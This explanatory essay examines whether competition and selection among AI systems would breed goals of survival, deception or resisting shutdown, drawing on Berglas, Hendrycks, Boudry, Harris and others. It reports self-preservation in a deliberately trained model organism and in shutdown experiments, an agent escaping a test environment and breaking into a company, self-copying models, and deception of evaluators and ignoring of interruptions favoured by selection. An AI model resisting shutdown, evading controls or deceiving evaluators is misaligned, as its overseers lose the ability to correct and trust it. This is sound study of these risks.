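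Developers could also train a model to have a lasting preference for survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One of these models played a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university keep the assistant available, citing the experience it had built up. The researchers trained in this preference on purpose, so the result shows only that a model can acquire one. Other researchers can use such a model to check whether their tests detect a preference they know is there.

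Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a good candidate for such tests. Zhang and colleagues varied eight features of the situation, including how severe the consequences were and how much freedom the agent had, and found that easing any one of them barely changed how often the model blocked the right step. A lasting preference would produce that pattern, but so would several separate reasons to resist, each sufficient on its own, because easing one feature would leave the other reasons in place. Easing all eight at once would help distinguish these explanations, since the separate reasons should then disappear while a lasting preference should remain.

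## The claim that survival is the only goal that lasts

Several writers expect competition to leave only AI systems with a lasting preference for survival, even if none has one yet. They argue that if agents with any other goal eventually die out, survival is the one real goal and the rest are temporary means to it. This is the strongest objection to the claim that "survivors survive" gives no agent an objective.

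They mostly direct this argument at Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any terminal goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions. A very intelligent paperclip machine would use its intelligence to make more paperclips rather than conclude that paperclips are pointless. Heylighen calls this sharp separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic.

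*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while the weak version says that each pairing is possible in some environment. Competition among many AIs is only one environment, so the weak version would still be true even if only survival-seekers could last there.

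### The machine that stopped making paperclips

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the usual view that survival is a means to a machine's other goals. The writer Anthony Berglas reverses this, arguing that people and machines have one "super goal", to exist, and that everything else serves it. In his account, an apple tree produces apples because people then look after it, and a machine makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off.

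Berglas imagines several superintelligent AIs that make paperclips and are no longer under human control. A random error causes one of them to lose the paperclip goal and revert to existing for its own sake. Because it no longer uses resources on useless paperclips, it becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stand for a while but won't return to that position once it falls.

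Berglas gives no figures, but the rule for two competing types supplies them. Suppose there are a million AIs, one of them a defector, and that making paperclips costs the others 1 per cent of their growth. The defector leaves about 1.01 copies for every copy that a paperclip maker leaves, so the ratio of defectors to paperclip makers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The two groups are equal after

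ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

| Generation | Defectors' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 463 | 0.01% |
| 926 | 1% |
| 1,388 | 50% |
| 1,851 | 99% |

If the AIs copied themselves every hour, the defectors would reach half the population in about 58 days. The time depends heavily on how large a disadvantage the goal is. It would take only 145 generations if the disadvantage were 10 per cent, and about 138,000 if it were 0.01 per cent.

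While defectors are rare, chance affects whether they spread. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) is that a new mutation's probability of taking over is roughly twice its advantage. If luck affects AIs as it affects organisms, a lone defector with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over. But the same error could happen again, and after 35 separate defections, at least one would more likely than not have succeeded.

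A more serious problem is the word "revert". If the AI protected itself only to make paperclips, an error that deleted the paperclip goal would also remove its reason to protect itself, and the AI would probably stop working. To leave the AI pursuing survival, the error would have to turn survival from a means into an end, which is a much more specific change.

Learning can produce changes of that general kind. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, discusses agents that learn to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding them only for beating the game fails in practice. Agents rewarded for exploring and collecting resources are much more likely to win, even though winning itself earns them no reward. So an agent that values the means can outperform one that values only the end. But the designers chose those means,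 and survival was not one of them.

### Guarding a goal

One reader told Berglas that the original paperclip-making AI would guard against changes in its values and destroy rivals while they were young, since that leads to more paperclips in the long run.

Suppose inspections reduce each paperclip maker's growth by 0.5 per cent and remove 5 per cent of defectors each generation. The ratio of defectors to paperclip makers then changes by a factor of 1.01 ÷ 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.964, each generation. Defectors become rarer, and if one in a million copies of a paperclip maker is a defector, they settle at about 28 per million. Removing 1.5 per cent of them each generation would be enough to stop them from spreading.

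Another contributor objected that an AI with several values might not know which variants to remove. For example, it might want paperclips now, high production later and a variety of designs. That uncertainty would make inspections less accurate, but they don't have to be very accurate to work.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent machine with a goal as narrow as making paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine would judge the switch by which choice leads to more paperclips, and would therefore normally keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as an ultimatum from a more powerful AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts,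 though even then its reason for changing comes from its old goal.

A paperclip maker that expected to lose to the defectors would have no reason to join them, because by its own standard it would do better to spend its last resources on paperclips. Competition could therefore eliminate the goal of making paperclips without giving any paperclip maker a reason to abandon it.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a designed superintelligence could not keep its goal because it would eventually rewrite its *utility function*, the rule by which it scores outcomes. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle. It gets 100 points for solving the puzzle and loses one point per step, so a two-step solution scores 98. If the program can change the rule so that every state scores infinity, solving the puzzle can't raise its score,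 so it leaves the puzzle unsolved.

Menezes expects an evolved superintelligence to put persistence before everything else, because evolution gives it an implicit goal of persistence, which he calls "almost tautological". He adds that protecting a designed AI's utility function could make the AI more dangerous by giving it more time to start its own evolutionary process.

The puzzle example assumes that the program chooses according to the number its rule will produce after the change. The original rule gives −1 to a one-step rewrite that leaves the puzzle unsolved, so a program that compared its options by that rule would solve the puzzle. Some learning agents do behave more like Menezes's program, as Metoyer's did when they reset their needs and neglected their task. But a designed AI need not become either inert or devoted to survival.

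Paperclip makers may not have to fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that agents with different values can use the same competitive strategies and differ only in what they finally do with their resources. A paperclip maker could postpone making paperclips and put everything into growth, as the defector does. The 1 per cent saving would then disappear, and selection would not favour either agent.

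This works less well if competition never ends, because the paperclip maker would have to postpone making paperclips forever. Selection also doesn't protect a goal that has no effect on behaviour. If one copy in a million corrupted the goal and nobody corrected the errors, about 63 per cent of lines would have lost the original goal after a million generations. Yudkowsky describes a possible safeguard in a proposal for tiny self-copying machines, whose instructions would be encrypted so that a single changed bit scrambles everything. An error would then produce a broken machine rather than one with a different goal.

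### Lasting without making copies

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that limited resources and competition are not enough for evolution. A long-burning star is more likely to be visible tonight, but its long life doesn't make future stars burn longer. Companies go bankrupt and occasionally start new companies, but the new ones seldom inherit much of the parent's character. His conditions for selection to build complex adaptations are stricter than Lewontin's three. The differences in traits and in reproduction must be substantial, the connection between traits and reproduction must last, inheritance must stay accurate over many generations, and new individuals must frequently replace a large part of the population.

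He uses an equation from the geneticist George Price to show why the amount of variation matters:

change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

The covariance measures how strongly a trait and reproductive success vary together. In the paperclip example, the trait is 1 for a defector and 0 for every other AI. With one defector in a million, the covariance is about one in 100 million, so the defectors' share hardly changes. When defectors make up half the population, their share rises by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. If every AI had the same goal, the covariance would be zero and selection could not change the goal.

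One reader of the essay pointed out that a single step of selection can cause trouble. If engineers built self-copying machines with a circuit that limits copying, a mutant without a working circuit would multiply exponentially, even if it never evolved anything new. Losing a goal that hinders survival or copying is similar, so Berglas's argument requires copies that inherit the loss, but not the long series of improvements that complex adaptations require. Berglas accepts that natural selection would not apply to a single AI without rivals, but he expects parts of such an AI to begin competing with each other.

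Davey Morse, who also sees evolution as a guide to AI, starts from the principle that surviving things have traits that help them survive. Morse says this only sounds tautological and finds it useful for prediction. Morse predicts that the core goal of AI agents will probably be to survive, rather than to serve people or make paperclips.

A critic replied that the most likely outcome can still be improbable. If survival had a 2 per cent chance of becoming the core goal and 98 other goals had 1 per cent each, AI would end up with some other goal 98 per cent of the time. The critic added that many traits in living things spread by chance, and thought that at most about 20 per cent of a genome like ours could be adaptive. Morse answered that a self-improving AI would have reasons for the changes it made. Chance is unlikely to preserve the paperclip goal in a population of a million once there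 are several hundred defectors, but it could determine which of several goals becomes common when they take equally few resources to pursue.

Morse also counts some kinds of persistence as evolution, such as a government lasting for decades. Another critic objected that if only one of something exists, there are no copies to test changes on, so a random change will probably make it worse. Morse replied that a growing company can survive a failed product and learn from it. That is true, but the company improves because managers compare its products and keep the ones that serve their aims. This is not evidence that the company's own goal is to survive.

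### A necessary condition and a purpose

Berglas's argument at least describes a process that could eliminate other goals. Jamie Freestone, in the essay that treats animals' goals as derived from self-perpetuation, offers a shorter argument that needs no competition:

1. An agent has to exist in order to pursue any goal.
2. Anything still pursuing a goal must therefore have kept itself going.
3. Self-perpetuation is therefore the final goal, and perhaps the only one.

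Freestone concedes that the underlying principle is tautological but finds it hard to deny. It is hard to deny, except that some things last because others maintain them. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a necessary condition for doing something is not the purpose of doing it. For example, novelists have to breathe to write, but breathing is not the purpose of writing novels.

Freestone also points out that every other goal requires self-perpetuation, which can occur without any other goal. Writing novels likewise requires breathing, which people can do without writing novels.

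The bacteria in one of Freestone's own examples respond to a cue, as the plankton that follow light do. They live in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which feeds them sugar, and their glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling chemical and glows when the concentration around it is high, which normally means it is inside a squid with many others. If an experimenter added enough of the chemical to open water, we would expect solitary bacteria to glow even though no squid was feeding them.

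Freestone is sceptical about goals in general and says that even survival isn't one in the strict sense. That makes the essay's position more consistent, but it gives up the claim that matters here, because if self-perpetuation is only an as-if goal, we can't use it to predict how an AI will rank its options. Freestone even allows that a powerful AI might destroy humanity in pursuit of some doomed project and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. Such an AI would have been following a goal other than survival.

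### Adapting to the point of extinction

In an older forum exchange about AIs that build improved versions of themselves, one participant said that nature "cares" only about survival, and that people should too if their main priority is to avoid being permanently wiped out. Another replied that people have many other goals, as their breakfast choices show. They added that populations often adapt so well to present conditions that they die out when conditions change, while less specialised species cope. The first answered that someone climbing a mountain that is sinking into the sea is still climbing.

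Suppose a species always has 10,000 members, and half are initially specialists that eat a single food. Specialists leave 5 per cent more offspring than generalists, but on average the food fails once in a thousand generations, and then every specialist starves. If the food lasts 200 generations, which has an 82 per cent chance of happening, specialists will outnumber generalists by about 17,000 to 1, so on average less than one generalist will be left. When the food eventually fails, the species dies out.

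The climbing comparison is fair if the climber's height represents current reproductive success, but a planner who wanted the species to last would have protected some generalists.

This also means that Berglas's calculation counts against his conclusion. An AI that wanted to last would keep backups and reserves for rare disasters. If these reduced its growth by 1 per cent, a defector that kept no reserves would spread through a population of such AIs just as the original defector spread among the paperclip makers. It would reach half the population in the same 1,390 generations, provided no disaster came first. The calculation therefore shows selection favouring rapid copying, even when that is a poor way to survive.

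Berglas himself notes that an AI that rewrites its own mind may be ending its earlier version's existence. He compares it to salmon, which die soon after they breed, and expects AIs that rewrite themselves to displace those that don't. But an AI whose goal was its own continued existence might refuse to be rewritten, and would then be displaced. In this example, a line of descent can last without any of its members having survival as a goal.

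### Intelligence instead of survival

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, proposes intelligence, rather than survival, as the goal that lasts. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that it would lose to rivals that value intelligence itself. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks agents under selection end up with drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, whatever goals they start with.

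Part of the argument is a version of Berglas's point about saving effort. As an AI's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. A rival that directly sought more capability would not have to do this work. The essay also uses the example of humans, whose inherited drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This is good evidence that intelligence changes how people pursue their goals, but weaker evidence that it replaces those goals with a desire for intelligence.

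A reader objected that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another critic noted that thinking uses energy, so selection removes intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. Someone replied that intelligence also brings in energy, and that the cleverest species on Earth has gained control of most of it. Both effects are real, and the balance depends on the environment. In Tierra, for example, parasites spread after losing nearly half the ancestor's code.

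The author also doubts that an AI could conquer the world without ever noticing that its goal was an accident of training. But an agent can notice this and still keep its goal. People who know that their love for their children came from evolution don't usually love their children less.

The author considers the most important objection to be that one AI might win early and prevent further competition. The author replies that the AI would still need intelligence to keep control, because it would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. That is probably true, but the AI could use that intelligence to protect its paperclips.

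Another critic thought the essay had misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which is about what a designer with a deep understanding of minds could build. The critic said nobody thinks that competition makes all goals equally likely. On that reading, Berglas and the 2026 essay make forecasts that the thesis doesn't contradict.

The essay lists observations that would count against its forecast, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changes. This makes the forecast a real prediction, and it also shows that the forecast rests mostly on assumptions other than "survivors survive." Berglas and the essay both start from the fact that whatever loses the competition disappears, but they reach different conclusions about which goals last because they make different assumptions about what wins.

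### What competition would spread

A narrower claim withstands these objections. If AIs copy themselves, the copies inherit differences in their goals, and some goals lead to fewer copies than others, those goals will tend to become rare unless someone corrects copying errors or removes the copies that deviate from them. This is a forecast about a population over many generations. Whether today's AI systems meet these conditions is a separate question.

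The winners might not aim at survival even then. Carlsmith describes "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maker would be reluctant to do this because it wants material for paperclips, and an agent that wanted to last would have reason to save some fuel. If burning everything is the faster strategy, neither can copy it without giving up what it wants.

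Carlsmith sees some pressure in this direction, because agents that value growth for its own sake may have an advantage over agents that value it as a means. But he doesn't conclude that anyone should adopt the locusts' values. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent some kinds of competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create such agents. The control this would take also frightens him, because whoever held it could use it to stop every other kind of growth and experiment.

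## Selection among AI systems and who sets the fitness function

People already copy AI systems in large numbers and drop the ones that do badly, so some kind of selection is under way. Researchers disagree about whether it is more like natural selection or the selective breeding of domestic animals, and therefore about whether it will produce systems that try to survive.

### From competition to selfish agents

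The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument starts from Lewontin's conditions:

1. AI agents will vary. Companies will adapt them to different tasks and set them different limits. One company might forbid its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because companies copy designs that work.
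3. Some designs will spread further than others. An agent with weaker limits has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking a rule pays.
4. Natural selection may therefore become a dominant force in AI development, as competition pushes companies and armies to use the most effective agents and supervise them less.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

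Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly, because what matters is the number of generations, and AI systems could go through many in minutes. He accepts that some developers may build altruistic agents, but thinks less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

In this argument, self-preservation is an instrumental goal. Hendrycks thinks agents might persuade their overseers that an off switch is a liability, or make themselves essential to a power grid. In *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he adds that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help information to spread. *The Selfish Machine* quotes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that if developers program advanced AI incorrectly, evolution will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else".

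The third step depends on what happens to agents that break rules. Inspections kept defectors rare among the paperclip makers. Courts and customers could likewise keep law-breaking agents rare by removing them faster than their extra profits let them multiply. Competition alone doesn't determine whether that will happen.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that selfishness doesn't follow when intelligent people do the selecting. Boudry's article for Human Progress illustrates this with dogs. Owners usually put down a dog that attacks a person, or at least don't let it breed, so most dogs are friendly. Breeders who wanted aggression towards other animals bred it into pit bulls and rottweilers.

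On this account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes and breeds by itself. AI is domesticated so far. Companies, regulators and customers all prefer obedient and helpful systems, and Boudry thinks they have selected for these traits so strongly that the systems can be annoyingly cautious and flattering. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

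One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI might also keep much of its docility at first. But if docile systems then left fewer copies than others, docility would become less common.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Viktor Müller, who studies virus evolution, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra is a safely confined example of an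 ecosystem. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the three researchers think evolvable AI systems could become dangerous long before they matched human intelligence.

AI systems could also evolve faster than animals, because they can pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, and compares choosing among existing models to Darwinian selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to have centralised, "absolute and complete" control over the reproduction of AI systems.

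They believe some current techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which are software bugs to fix and programming exercises. He is right that this is breeding, because although the agents rewrite their own code, their scores on those tests largely determine which of them become parents.

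Müller and his co-authors also doubt that breeding is safe. Farmers select animals for traits like fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and human control depends on humans being more intelligent. Boudry again points to chess programs, which have stayed easy to control, but these programs can't act outside their game.

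They also object that nobody is in overall charge of the selection. Once a developer publishes an AI model, anyone can copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company might select for docility, while a social media platform selects for whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry compares this to the countless farmers who bred medieval crops, and thinks that having many different breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on selfishness. This argument is persuasive for traits on which breeders' preferences differ, but a variety of breeders gives less protection against a trait that helps a system pass nearly everyone's tests, such as seeming more reliable than it is.

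If some AI systems escaped, attempts to delete them would favour versions that were good at avoiding it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while escaped systems need people, for example to keep the electricity on.

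Boudry published a shorter version of his reply, "Domesticated, not feral", in the same journal in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a thousand tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure, but the system would fail about 100 times in a million tasks. A breeder who relies on tests may also select for systems that behave differently when tested, as happened with the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves.

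Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a breeder who missed a dangerous trait in one dog put only a few people at risk, whereas a company may run millions of copies of the same model.

Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. Self-copying would make an ecosystem possible, but selection would begin only if the copies kept running, varied and made more copies.

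They think the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is conclusive. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

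### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry thinks fears of AI domination depend on confusing two meanings of "goal". In his view, an evolved creature has drives that persist across situations, a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas a digital system has narrow targets that depend on its instructions and no notion of a self to preserve. He applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose wing markings fool predators leaves more offspring, so its genes benefit from the deception. But once a language model is in use, he argues, whether it deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

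He draws here on *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler points out that every animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that stayed alive long enough to breed. Self-preservation was a precondition for everything else they did. In machine learning, selection acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. When a model answers badly in training, an algorithm adjusts many of them slightly. The model doesn't die, so training doesn't automatically favour avoiding death.

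We shouldn't expect a trained system to fear death merely because animals do. But training could still produce a lasting goal, and the shutdown experiments suggest that some models already base their actions on what will happen to them.

Some of Boudry's readers thought he was describing older systems. One noted that agents can now pursue goals for much longer than chatbots could, and expected them to develop more lasting identities. Another cited a recent incident in which an agent using OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called this functional self-preservation. The incident is good evidence that agents can get around controls, but an agent might do that to finish a task rather than to survive.

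Drexler's point also applies only to training. Once a model is in use, people can select whole systems by copying an agent that makes money and shutting down one that doesn't.

### A market that selected for silence

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection. Each run had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and made a replacement by having the model rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

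In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote. A third set of runs had no money, and the researchers removed and copied agents at random. They ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
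|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Penalizing agents for using tokens made them much less accurate, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selecting against long answers also selected against correct ones. When prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose, though not by a statistically significant amount, which helps to rule out the rewriting as the cause of the drop.

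The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent writing 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt in its fifth round, while one writing 160 would last until its seventeenth. Selection for lasting longer made the agents write less by spreading prompts that contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" but did not tell agents to stay solvent.

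The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and real customers would often notice wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that people in some fields can't or don't check an AI's work. Boudry could fairly call the experiment domestication, since the researchers wrote the payment rule, but it also shows that breeders can produce a trait they didn't intend.

### When AI systems design their successors

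Pilgrim and colleagues had a model rewrite short prompts. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what would happen if AI systems designed entire successors. Genetic mutations are usually small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree, in which no line of descent returns to an earlier design. The AI systems propose successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. That allocation is the fitness function:

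*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × *y*ₘ(*t*)

Here *y*ₘ is the amount of program *m* now running, *f*ₘ is its fitness, and *Q*ₙₘ is the chance that it designs program *n* as its successor. People control *f* but not *Q*.

If offspring are always identical to their parents, average fitness can't fall. Fisher proved that it rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For the types A and B at the start of this report, the variance is 0.0025 and the mean is 1.05, so the mean rises by about 0.0024 in the first step. Average fitness can fall among self-designing AI systems, because they may design successors less fit than themselves.

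A program's long-run success therefore depends on its descendants. Harris measures it by the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which the program's line grows per generation in the long run:

*g* = limit, as *s* grows, of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

*Z*(*s*) is the total amount of the program's descendants after *s* generations. Suppose program P has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program R and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, one unit of P has become 2 units and one unit of R about 58. P has the higher fitness but the lower lineage exponent, 1 compared with 1.5 for R.

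Harris proves that fitness will concentrate at the highest value the programs can reach if two conditions hold. First, fitness must have an upper limit. Second, every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself. If P has a 10 per cent chance of doing this, its line develops as follows:

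| Generation | Locked copies of P (fitness 2) | Other descendants (fitness 1) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

Mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.1 in the first generation, then climbs back towards 2 as the locked copies multiply. Without them, it would have stayed at 1. If fitness had no upper limit, new designs could keep appearing that were fit enough to outnumber all the locked copies. If most of each one's successors were useless, a large part of the population could be useless at any time.

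### Deception that raises the score

High fitness is good for people only if the fitness function measures what they want. Harris considers a score that adds an AI's real capability to its success in deceiving the people who evaluate it:

*f* = *f*_capability + *f*_deception

If the two traits evolve independently and the earlier conditions hold, Harris proves that both parts of the score will approach their maximum.

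Suppose programs are copied in proportion to their scores. An honest program scores 10, and an equally capable one gains another 3 points by misleading its evaluators. The deceptive program's share then grows by a factor of 1.3 relative to the honest one's in each generation. If 1 per cent of programs are deceptive at first, they will outnumber the honest ones after 18 generations. If deception added only 0.1 points, this would take 462 generations. In both cases, this would happen even though the evaluators had full control over which programs to run.

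This weakens Boudry's claim that a deceptive model has nothing at stake. If evaluators decide which systems get copied, deceiving them can affect how many copies a system has. Like the moth, a system could have the trait that gets it copied without representing more copies as a goal. Boudry also argues that deception reduces fitness because AI companies respond to it by retraining their models. That is true when the companies detect the deception, but in Harris's example the programs gain points only from deception that works.

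Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests of performance instead of human judgement. Programs might still find ways to cheat the tests, but deceiving people would no longer help them reproduce. This should help, although it depends on deception and capability being independent. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, accuracy fell because it was linked to a trait that had a price. Similarly, if the abilities that help a program pass an automated test also make it better at deceiving people, deception could spread even though it adds nothing to the score. If deceptive programs were instead 4 points less capable, they would score 9 and lose to the honest ones.

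High fitness in nearly all programs doesn't rule out a disaster if a single program could cause one. Harris's model also leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and assumes that people keep control of the computers. As long as they do, a system that drops its task to exist for its own sake, as Berglas imagines, will spread only if people keep giving it computing power.

### When would a score favour survival?

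People can choose the score used to select AI systems, but whatever behavior raises that score spreads. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, careful working spread under one rule and silence spread under the other. A tendency to resist shutdown could also spread if it raised the score.

Suppose a company allocates computing power according to how many jobs an agent finishes. Each agent gets 100 jobs, and people try to interrupt five of them. An agent that stops when told to finishes 95 jobs, while an agent that ignores the interruptions finishes 100, so selection favours ignoring them. If the company deducts two points for each ignored interruption, the second agent scores 90, and selection favours stopping. Selection would then also favour an agent that ignored interruptions only when nobody was recording them.

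Neither rule necessarily produces a goal of survival. An agent bred under the first rule might refuse to stop mid-job but let people delete it once the job was done. A company that rewarded agents for hours of continuous operation would be more likely to breed one that resisted shutdown whatever it was doing.
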